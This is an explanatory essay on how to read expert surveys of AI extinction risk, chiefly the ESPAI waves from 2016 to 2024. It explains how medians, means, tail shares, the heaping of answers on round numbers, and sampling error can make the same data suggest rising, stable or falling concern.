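# Medians, Means and Tail Shares in Surveys of Expert Belief about AI Catastrophe

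## The surveys behind the five percent figure

Surveys of expert belief about AI catastrophe ask people who work on AI how likely it is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

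The best-known number from the series is 5%, which was the median, or middle, answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the wave that AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median on a closely related question was 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, the median on the original question stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. A reader can therefore find support in the same series for the view that expert concern held steady, fell or doubled. Much of the confusion clears up once the reader knows who answered which question and what each summary measures.

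### Who answered

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in the 2016 wave and 738 in the 2022 wave. Both waves surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The 2022 wave ran from June to August, and invitations went to a randomly chosen half of the people who had published at either conference in 2021. It repeated almost all of the 2016 questions word for word, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

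*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next wave, which was far larger and was the first since the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The survey expanded to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. In October 2023 the organisers emailed 20,066 addresses, of which about 1,600 bounced. From the rest, 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The organisers paid respondents $50 each, after a pilot in which offering money substantially raised the response rate. They also kept the invitation vague about the subject so that it would not attract mainly people with strong views.

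For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press summary of the survey. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The move from two venues to six could by itself have shifted the results between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample with the whole sample and found very similar opinions where they checked. They also looked for signs that people who declined to answer differed from those who did, and found nothing that would greatly affect the results, but this check is limited because 85% of the people they contacted did not respond. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey acknowledge that it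 probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. In every wave, respondents qualified by publishing AI research, which is not evidence of forecasting skill.

### What the questions asked

Four ESPAI questions deal with catastrophe on the scale of extinction. In the oldest, the outcome question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assign probabilities adding up to 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, good on balance, neutral, bad on balance, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

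*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the median answers from 2016 as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from the best outcome to the worst. These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. This is not a mistake, because each median comes from a different ordering of the respondents, and the person in the middle usually changes from one outcome to the next. The 5% for the worst outcome is the first figure in the famous series.

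The other three are direct questions, each of which asks for a single probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in the time they allow:

- The general version names "future AI advances" as the cause, with no time limit.
- The loss-of-control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
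- The hundred-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

The hundred-year version was new in 2023, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the wave otherwise kept almost all of the earlier wordings. Each respondent in 2023 saw the outcome question and one direct question chosen at random, and about half got the general version. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods presents this as a safeguard, since everyone who completed the survey gave a view on something like extinction in two separate ways. The direct questions went to far fewer people in 2022, when 149 answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version, compared with 559 for the outcome question.

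Unlike the direct questions, the outcome question is conditional on HLMI, so somebody who thinks HLMI impossible still has to answer as though it had arrived. In principle, answers to the outcome question should not rise merely because HLMI has come to look more likely. Answers to the general version can, even among people whose view of HLMI's effects has not changed. The hundred-year version is also sensitive to when respondents expect HLMI to arrive. Portfolio reports that the year by which respondents collectively gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2061 in the 2016 wave to 2042 in the 2024 wave.

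Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Extinction caused by losing control of AI systems is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so no consistent person can think it more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet in 2023, respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5% and 16.2%. The loss-of-control figures were also higher in 2022. No respondents contradicted themselves, because none saw both versions. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, and the gap between the 2023 means is more than two and a half times its standard error, so the wording is the most likely cause. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture.

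Whatever the reason, the two wordings produced medians five points apart, a gap as large as the whole rise in the general version's median between 2023 and 2024. This is a good reason to be wary of the claim that the median rose from 5% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, since the first figure comes from the outcome question and the second from the general version.

### The published results

The table gives the results by question and wave. The 2022 and 2023 figures are from Grace and colleagues, and the 2016 median is from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The 2024 figures are second-hand, from Portfolio and from *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The n column gives the number of people who answered, and a dash means the figure does not appear in any of these sources.

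| Question | Wave | n | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| | 2024 | – | – | – | – |
| General version | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | – |
| | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Loss-of-control version | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
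| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | – |
| Hundred-year version | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | – |
| Three direct versions, lowest to highest | 2023 | 2,637 | 5% to 10% | 14.4% to 19.4% | 41.2% to 51.4% |
| Three direct versions, pooled | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

The most serious gap is the missing 2024 result for the outcome question. None of Portfolio, SMARTmania or the AI Impacts page presenting the 2024 report gives it. Without it, the only series that begins in 2016 ends in 2023, and the only evidence that the median rose comes from a different question, whose series begins in 2022.

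The two press accounts of 2024 agree on the numbers but attach the 10% median to different groups. Portfolio reports it for the general version alone, while SMARTmania reports it for all 1,489 people who answered any direct question. Both can be right, because if 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher, the pooled median was at least 10%.

The 2023 shares for the direct questions have a similar problem. In one passage Grace and colleagues describe them as the people who gave more than 10%, but their abstract and chart count everyone who gave 10% or more. The second reading is the one to use, and the choice matters because so many people answer with a round number like 10%.

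The table also suggests that the answers are widely spread. In every row with both figures, the mean is well above the median, and for the general version in 2023 it is more than three times as high. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asks 241 AI models the same question, notes that the 1,321 answers from 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Because the answers vary so much, small samples give rough averages. The 2022 mean for the general version, from 149 people, has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the rise from 15.7% to 16.2% a year later is not evidence of a change.

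### Four summaries and a curve

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if there is an even number of them. The tail share is the proportion of respondents whose answer is at or above a threshold, which is 10% here unless another is named. The arithmetic mean, or simply the mean, is the sum of the answers divided by their number.

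The geometric mean of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product, or equivalently the average of their logarithms converted back. It depends on the ratios between answers, so raising an answer from 1% to 2% has the same effect as raising it from 10% to 20%. Some analysts take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or one to four. Grace and colleagues publish no geometric mean of either kind for the catastrophe questions, and computing one from their answers would require some adjustment, because a single answer of 0% makes the result zero.

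All four summaries describe the same distribution of answers, which an exceedance curve shows in full. For every probability *x*, the curve gives the proportion of respondents who answered *x* or more. It starts at 100% on the left, because everybody answers at least zero, and it can only fall or stay level as *x* grows. The tail share is the height of the curve at 10%. The median is the value of *x* at which the curve drops through 50%. The mean is the area under the curve. Published reports usually give only a few points on the curve. The three available for the 2023 outcome question are that 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%.

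Two invented panels of ten experts show how far the summaries can part company. These are their answers, in percent:

- Panel A: 0.1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50
- Panel B: 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10

Suppose that panel B is the same group as panel A, surveyed a few years later. Whether its concern about AI has grown depends on which statistic is used. The median is 5% both times. The tail share rises from 30% to 40%, but the mean falls from 9.9% to 5.8%. The geometric mean of the probabilities rises from 3.5% to 4.4%.

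If each expert keeps the same place in the order, five of the ten have raised their answers, three have not changed theirs, and the two most alarmed have come down to 10%, one from 20% and the other from 50%. Those two falls take 50 points off the total and the five rises add only 8.9, so the mean drops. The geometric mean depends on ratios. The two falls divide the product of the answers by two and by five, or by ten in all. The least worried expert's rise from 0.1% to 1% is enough to cancel that reduction, so the other four rises increase the geometric mean. AI Impacts cannot trace individual changes like these between actual waves of ESPAI, because it draws a new sample each time and can compare only whole sets of answers.

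Points on the two exceedance curves show where the disagreement comes from.

| Share of the panel answering at least | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 90% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Panel B | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

B's curve is level with or above A's up to 10%, but beyond that it drops to zero while A's continues to 50%. Because the curves cross, "more concerned" has no single meaning for these panels. If B's curve had stayed level with or above A's throughout, none of the four summaries could have been lower for B than for A.

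### Describing a group and combining its beliefs

People use these summaries in two ways. The first is to describe what a group believes. For example, "Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave at least a 10% chance" describes the respondents, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what AI eventually does. The second is to combine the beliefs into one probability that somebody could act on, as a patient with five medical opinions might want a single estimate of the odds.

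The mean of 9.9% describes panel A poorly, because seven of the ten experts gave 5% or less, but it has a clear rationale as a way of combining their estimates. Someone who planned to pick one of the ten at random and adopt that expert's belief would have an overall probability of 9.9% before the draw. Half of that comes from the one expert who said 50%, which is reasonable if she is as likely as any of the others to be right. Other ways of combining the estimates give her less weight, and specialists disagree about which is best.

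Grace and colleagues both combine respondents' beliefs and describe the group in the same paper. To forecast HLMI, they collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a smooth probability curve to the three points and averaged the curves across all respondents. The result, which they call the aggregate forecast, gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. No respondent necessarily holds this combined belief. They describe the group when they report that 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more.

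The familiar sentence "experts put the risk at 5%" presents the middle answer from a widely divided group as a joint estimate that the group never made. A joint estimate would also require some reason to think that the respondents know the answer, whereas a description of their opinions would not. Grace and colleagues note that subject experts have often forecast badly, though averages of many noisy guesses have sometimes proved fairly accurate in other fields. Whether concern grew between 2016 and 2024 is a question about what respondents believed, so the answer doesn't depend on whether they were right about AI.

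## Why the median can stay at five percent while answers change

The median is the probability that divides the respondents in half, and the tail share is the proportion of respondents who answer 10% or higher. Two exceedance curves can therefore fall through 50% of respondents at the same probability and still have very different heights at a probability of 10%.

If the median is 5%, at least half the respondents answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less. The tail share, here the share who answered 10% or more, can still range from zero, if everyone in the upper half answered exactly 5%, to just under one half, if everyone above the middle respondent answered 10% or more.

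### How far the 2023 answers could have moved

The 2023 outcome question shows how much answers can change in practice without moving the median. Grace and colleagues had 2,704 answers. Of these, 42.2% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, about 20% put it from 5% to just under 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. If the respondents were ordered from least to most worried, the middle one, who answered 5%, would be in the second group, with about 8% of all respondents between her and the group's lower end and about 12% between her and its upper end.

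Most respondents could have answered differently without changing the median. The roughly 1,140 people who answered below 5% could all have answered 0%, or all 5%. The roughly 1,030 who answered 10% or more could all have answered 100%, or all 5%, which would have cut the tail share from 38% to zero. Even if no answer had moved across 5% or 10%, the mean, which was actually 9%, could have been anywhere from about 5% to about 42% while the median stayed at 5%.

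The median stays at 5% unless enough respondents move their answers above or below that value. In 2023, about 210 respondents would have had to drop below 5% to lower it, and about 325 would have had to move up to 10% or more to raise it to 10%.

The median came much closer to rising in 2022, when 48% of 559 respondents gave 10% or more. If about a dozen people had answered 10% instead of 5%, that group would have become a majority. The medians for 2016, 2022 and 2023 would then have been 5%, 10% and 5%, and reporters would have had to explain an apparent doubling and halving of expert concern.

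### Why answers collect on round numbers

In ESPAI, the median tends to stay at 5% and then jump because of heaping, the bunching of answers on round numbers. If respondents used every value between 5% and 10%, the median would climb through 6%, 7% and 8% as more of them grew worried. Heaping is common wherever people estimate a quantity. *A method of correction for heaping error in the variables* gives the example of breastfeeding, where the most commonly reported durations are 6, 12, 18 and 24 months.

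Some of the most detailed evidence on how people round probabilities comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of events such as living to 75, losing their job or leaving an inheritance. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence that respondents round their answers, some much more coarsely than others. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended the work to seven waves between 2002 and 2014, each with 22 to 38 such questions. Answers that were not multiples of 5 were uncommon and were mostly near the ends of the scale, such as 1% or 98%. About half the respondents gave finer answers in the tails (below 25% or above 75%) than in the centre, while about one in twenty did the reverse.

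Most answers about AI catastrophe fall in the lower tail, so a fair number of people probably answer 1%, 2% or 3%. Fewer are likely to answer 6% to 9%, because those numbers are too high to express a tiny chance and lie between two round numbers, 5% and 10%.

The meaning of a 5% answer depends on why the respondent rounded. Giustinelli and colleagues mention two possible reasons, which Manski and Molinari had raised earlier. Respondents may have a more exact figure in mind and simplify it for the questionnaire, or they may round to convey that they have only a vague idea. In the first case, a respondent who answers 5% might actually believe the figure is, say, 6.5%. In the second, there may be no exact belief to recover, and requiring answers to the nearest tenth of a percent would only produce false detail.

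AI researchers may round less than the people in the American study, since Giustinelli and colleagues found finer answers among the better educated. Any rounding in ESPAI is the respondents' own, because the form let them enter any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put an adapted version of the general question to an audience at Harvard, notes that the original took free-form numerical answers. The Harvard survey offered ranges instead, so its median before the event was a range, "40–60%".

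ESPAI's results show clear signs of rounding. Every published median for the catastrophe questions is either 5% or 10%. The interquartile ranges, the distances between the lower and upper quartiles, are even stronger evidence. Grace and colleagues report 19 points for the general version in both 2022 and 2023, 29 points for the loss-of-control version in both years, and 19.9 points for the hundred-year version. These distances would be odd if answers were spread smoothly, but they make sense if the quartiles are 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20%, with respondents using fine values near zero and round ones higher up.

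### Why the median jumped from five to ten

If none of a survey's 1,001 respondents answers between 5% and 10%, and 500 answer 10% or more, the middle answer, which is the median, is 5%. When one more person moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%. The 499 moves that could have come before would have raised the tail share from almost nothing to just under half without changing the median. In a real survey, a few people do answer 7% or 8%, so the median could occasionally land there, but not many more people would have to move up to raise it further.

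The 2023 results for the direct questions show the effect of this threshold. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control version, because it was the only one with a median of 10%. The other two had medians of 5%, so fewer than half of their respondents can have answered 10% or more. The loss-of-control version's median was twice that of the others, even though the shares answering 10% or more differed by at most 10.2 percentage points.

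For the general version, the same reasoning puts the 2023 tail share between 41.2% and 50%. Portfolio reports a median of 10% in the 2024 wave, so the share was at least 50% by then. It had therefore risen, but the two medians alone don't show whether it rose by a fraction of a point or by nine points or more.

The pooled answers to all three direct versions give a narrower estimate. If the loss-of-control version had a share of 51.4% in 2023, one of the others had 41.2% and the third lay between 41.2% and 50%, then the pooled share was between 44% and 48%. Portfolio gives 51% for the pooled answers in 2024. If the three versions went to respondents in similar proportions both times, the share rose by roughly three to seven points. The median therefore doubled even though perhaps only one respondent in twenty had crossed the 10% line.

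Rounding can also turn a small change in a person's belief into a larger change in her answer. Somebody who rounds to the nearest multiple of five will write 5% if she believes the risk is 7%, but 10% if her estimate rises to 8%. Giustinelli and colleagues deal with this by treating each answer as a range. They look at how coarsely a person rounds across many questions, separately for the tails and the centre of the scale, and then replace each of her answers with the range of beliefs that could have produced it.

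A crude version of their method shows how much rounding could matter in ESPAI. If everybody rounded to the nearest multiple of five, a median answer of 5% would mean that the middle belief was between 2.5% and 7.5%, and a median answer of 10% would put it between 7.5% and 12.5%. The middle belief could then have risen by anything from almost zero to nearly ten points between 2023 and 2024. If some people round to the nearest ten, their answer of 10% could stand for anything from 5% to 15%. The ranges for the two years would then overlap, so the two medians would not show that the middle belief had risen at all.

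### How much chance there is in a heaped median

Heaping accounts for much of the apparent precision of three consecutive medians of exactly 5%. For smoothly distributed answers, the standard error of the median is approximately 1/(2*f*√*n*), where *n* is the number of respondents and *f* is the density of answers at the median, a measure of how tightly they cluster there. At a heap the density is very high, so the formula gives a standard error close to zero. A new sample would probably produce exactly the same median, as the formula implies, but if the median did change, it would likely jump to 10%, and the near-zero standard error doesn't reflect that possibility.

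The tail share gives a better idea of the risk that the median will move by chance. Suppose that 48% of researchers eligible for the 2022 survey would have answered 10% or more on the outcome question. In random samples of 559 people, that share would vary around 48% with a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 559), or 2.1 percentage points. 50% is 0.95 standard errors above 48%, and about 17% of results in a normal distribution lie above that point. So about one in six new samples would have shown a median of 10%, even if no one's opinion had changed.

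The table shows the same calculation for the other published shares reported with a sample size. Each calculation assumes that the share in the sample equals the true share among eligible researchers, and that hardly anyone gives an answer from 6% to 9%.

| Question and wave | Share giving 10% or more | n | Published median | Chance that a fresh sample would give the other median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
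| Outcome question, 2022 | 48% | 559 | 5% | 17% |
| Outcome question, 2023 | 38% | 2,704 | 5% | practically zero |
| Loss-of-control version, 2023 | 51.4% | 661 | 10% | 24% |
| Three direct versions pooled, 2024 | 51% | 1,489 | 10% | 22% |

The first two rows have the same median, but one is fragile while the other, from 2023, is very secure. In 2023 the tail share was almost 13 standard errors below one half. The median was also secure against a drop below 5%, because the share of respondents who gave at least 5% was 57.8%, about eight standard errors above one half.

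Both of the 10% medians could more easily have come out differently in another sample. The 2024 figure is especially uncertain because the press reports round the share to a whole number. If the share was really 50.5%, the chance of a fresh sample showing a median of 5% would be about 35%, and if it was 51.5%, about 12%. These calculations account only for chance variation between samples. They treat the people who replied as a random sample of those eligible, which a response rate of 10% or 15% is too low to guarantee.

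### What the median does well

The median's most important advantage in a survey like this one is that it limits how much any one person can distort the result. A respondent who types 50 when she means 5, or who answers 100% to make a point, counts only as one person above the middle. The median also limits distortion at the bottom of the scale. AI Impacts concedes that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might more accurately be tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this doesn't affect the median.

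Because many respondents answered exactly 5%, the median can also stay there when some answers are missing. Some critics suspect that researchers who find the subject silly gave up on the survey or skipped the questions about extinction, leaving the worried ones overrepresented. AI Impacts tested this on the 2023 data by assuming the worst case, in which the 5% of people who dropped out were the least concerned, and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the later, direct questions. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers to the outcome question and the 45th percentile for the direct questions. Both of those values are also 5%.

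Errors by a minority have little effect on the median, but if something about a question pushes most people's answers in the same direction, the median moves with them. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 case in which Karger and colleagues told one group of respondents about some very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". That group's answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. AI Impacts doubts that the people behind ESPAI's 5% median had anything so small in mind, since a person who was thinking of one in a million and wanted a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who have not. Both replies are reasonable, but the first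 only covers people who already had a tiny number in mind, and Karger's result raises the possibility that people form a different number when they are asked differently.

The median is easy to put into words. A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Katja Grace defends the extinction questions by saying it is important to know whether most of the researchers believe existential risk is a concern. If a 5% chance is enough to count as a concern, the median provides something very close to an answer.

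### The disagreement behind the middle answer

A group can have a median of 5% whether its members nearly agree or hardly agree at all, so the median alone doesn't show that most experts put the risk near 5%. In 2023, the median answer to the general version of the question was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The 241 AI models in the same study agreed much more closely. Their median was 10%, the same as that of the human respondents in 2024, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%.

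In *expert survey on ai risk*, a Vox report on the 2023 survey, Piper (2024) concluded that it is reasonable to turn to experts when the future is unclear, but that on this subject even leading machine-learning researchers "disagree with one another and are radically uncertain". The commentator Richard Hanania went further in discussing the December 2024 wave. The chart he reproduced had a median of 10% and quartiles of 1% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He argued that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that these figures show the field "can't agree on anything".

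Piper's phrase covers both disagreement between respondents and the uncertainty each of them has, which the median conceals in different ways. A person who answers 5% is already expressing some uncertainty. Much of the spread in ESPAI reflects this individual uncertainty rather than a split between optimists and pessimists. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

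The answers have some use even without a consensus. Grace and colleagues draw the modest conclusion from the same spread that there can be no strong evidence, understood by all the experts, that a catastrophe is certain or implausible. That would be worth knowing even if none of the individual probabilities deserved much trust. A reader commenting under Hanania's post argues that extinction risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy. If so, much of the disagreement would matter less for decisions than it seems to, though this can hardly be true of the people who answered 0%.

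The heap of answers at 5% also hides differences between groups. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everybody else, and takes this as proof that highly concerned people are not responsible for the headline result. The argument holds for the claim that the median is at least 5%, but it doesn't show that the two groups answered alike, since one could have a tail share of 20% and the other 45% with the same median. Grace and colleagues note that people who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher numbers.

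Publishing the quartiles alongside the median would add only two numbers and would show much of the change that the median misses. In 2023, the general version had a median of 5% and an interquartile range of 19 points, which suggests quartiles of 1% and 20%. Hanania does not say which version his 2024 figures of 1%, 10% and 25% describe, but they fit the pooled answers that Portfolio reports, in which 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. If the two sets of figures are roughly comparable, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the upper quartile from 20% to 25%, while the lower quartile stayed at 1%.

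## The share of experts giving ten percent or more

The tail share on the outcome question fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a drop too large to be sampling noise. In the 2024 wave, the tail share for the three direct questions together was 51%, but most of the apparent increase from 2023 comes from comparing different questions.

### What a threshold leaves out

A tail share records only whether each answer reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, an answer of 90% counts the same as 10%, and 9% counts the same as zero. SMARTmania describes a series of interviews with current and former staff of the big AI companies, including two people whose answers would count the same. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half and compares it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers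 absurdly high.

The ESPAI respondents who gave 10% or more are just as mixed. In 2023, they made up 47% of those who answered the general version. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of all answers to that question ran up to 70%. About one respondent in twenty therefore gave 70% or more, which is roughly one in nine of those who gave at least 10%. For the 2024 wave, Portfolio reports that 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or more and 26% were 25% or more, so the answers of at least 10% were split almost equally between those below 25% and those at 25% or above.

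The share omits this detail but has a definite meaning, unlike results from surveys that use words instead of numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is also a kind of tail share, but each respondent chose their own threshold for "plausible", which might be 1% for one person and 20% for another. The figure is close to ESPAI's 38%, but nobody can tell whether the similarity means anything.

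A tail share also measures how likely people think a catastrophe is, not how much they worry about it compared with other things. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict ESPAI, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

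### Why ten percent

The main merit of the 10% threshold is practical, since nothing about extinction singles out that number. Answers heap at round numbers, so few lie just below 10%, and lowering the threshold to 8% would hardly change the count. On the direct questions, 10% also divides respondents into two groups of similar size, whereas a threshold of 1% or 90% would put nearly everybody on the same side.

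The figure also comes up in public debate. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. His claim is much stronger than a 10% answer to the general version of the ESPAI question, which has no time limit.

Risk management provides a stronger argument for the ten percent threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* states that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The article reports on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophe in that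 study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

This standard does not justify a 10% threshold for ESPAI, where the period is longer and the harm is greater. A 10% chance over five years is a risk of about 2% a year, while a 10% chance over a century is about 0.1% a year if the risk is constant, so an ESPAI answer of 10% is far less alarming in that respect. But extinction is vastly worse than a million deaths, so a regulator who found 10% intolerable for the smaller disaster would presumably want a much lower limit for extinction.

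A journalist writing about the 2023 outcome question could truthfully report that most AI researchers see a real chance of disaster (using a threshold of 5%), that a large minority do (10%), or that only a small minority see a high chance (25%).

The choice of threshold mostly affects emphasis within a single wave, but between waves it can change the direction of the result. In the invented panels of ten experts, the share giving at least 10% rose, while the share giving at least 25% fell from 10% to zero. An analyst who chose the threshold after seeing the answers could report whichever trend she preferred. Fixing the threshold in advance or publishing the whole exceedance curve prevents this. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers from 2023, so anyone can draw the curve for that wave.

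AI Impacts uses a 5% threshold when it compares answers to the outcome question by seniority. The share giving at least 5% was 62.3% among people with 100 or more citations, 56.3% among those with 10,000 or more, and 48.0% among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field. AI Impacts concludes that seniority made little difference, which is fair for most of the groups. But fewer than half of the longest-serving researchers gave 5% or more, so their median was below the well-known figure of 5%. A threshold at the overall median is good for detecting this kind of difference, but it doesn't show how many of the same people gave 10% or 50%.

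### Whether the fall from 48% to 38% was chance

The drop of ten points between 2022 and 2023 is the largest change in any tail share that Grace and colleagues report for the catastrophe questions. Checking it against sampling noise takes one line of arithmetic. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference between their shares is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) = 0.023,

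or 2.3 percentage points. The drop is 4.3 times as large. If the true share had been the same in both years, random sampling would produce a gap this wide less than once in 50,000 tries. A 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 5.5 to 14.5 points. Over four-fifths of the variance comes from the 2022 sample, which was much smaller, so even a far bigger 2023 wave would not have made the estimate much more precise.

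The calculation treats both waves as random samples of one population, although AI Impacts added four venues in 2023. Authors from the added venues could have caused the drop, but only if they were much less worried than those from the original two. If half of the 2023 respondents came from the original venues and 48% of them still gave 10% or more, then only 28% of the others did, a gap of 20 points. If only a third came from the original venues, the gap would be 15 points. Grace and colleagues found a close match between the two sets of authors, which makes a difference of that size unlikely.

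Changes to the questionnaire are harder to dismiss. The wording of the outcome question stayed the same, but AI Impacts lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" among the differences from 2022. The 2023 wave also added questions about a wider range of risks. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. Respondents who have just thought about these dangers may put more probability on "bad on balance" and less on the worst outcome. This is speculation, but it is easy to test with the released data, because the survey randomly selected which respondents saw those questions first.

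Another reason for caution is that the evidence for a ten-point drop rests on a single question. The general version shows no comparable fall. Its median in 2022 was 5%, so at most half of the 149 people who answered it gave 10% or more. In 2023 the share was 47%, so it fell by about three points at most and may have risen. With so few answers in 2022, the standard error of this comparison is a little over four points, so it cannot firmly rule out a larger fall among researchers as a whole. The mean on the single question that shows the drop also fell, but it summarises the same answers and so is not a second piece of evidence.

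### "At least" and "more than"

For continuous quantities such as height or weight, counting people at or above a value gives the same share as counting only those above it. When answers heap on round numbers, the two shares can differ greatly. In invented panel B, four out of ten experts answered exactly 10% and none went higher, so the share giving at least 10% is 40% and the share giving more than 10% is zero.

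On the 2023 outcome question, 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and about 10% of respondents gave at least 25%. The share who gave more than 10% could be anywhere between those two shares, depending on how many people wrote exactly 10. Few respondents are likely to write 11%, 12% or 13%, so in practice "more than 10%" means something like "15% or more", and "at least 10%" means much the same as "8% or more".

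For the direct questions in 2023, Grace and colleagues report the share of experts giving "at least" ten percent in some places and "greater than" ten percent in others. The journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, has the same discrepancy, with "at least" in the abstract and "greater than" in the body.

The published shares must include the people who answered exactly 10%. The highest share, 51.4%, belongs to the loss-of-control version, whose median was 10%. If more than half of the respondents had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.

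The wrong wording had spread before the journal version appeared. AI Impacts wrote on its blog that a third to a half of participants "gave 10% or more", but wrote "over 10%" in a January 2024 post on X, which DailyAI reproduced. IFLScience quoted the "greater than 10 percent" sentence from the paper. It also described the 5% medians for the general and hundred-year versions of the question as mean predictions, although the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. Its article therefore understated the means and overstated the share of participants who gave more than 10%.

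### The rise from 2023 to 2024, like for like

The 13-point difference between the 38% from 2023 and the 51% from the 2024 wave may not be a real rise, because the two figures come from different questions. Both are shares of AI researchers who gave 10% or more to something like human extinction, but the 38% comes from the outcome question and the 51% from the three direct questions pooled.

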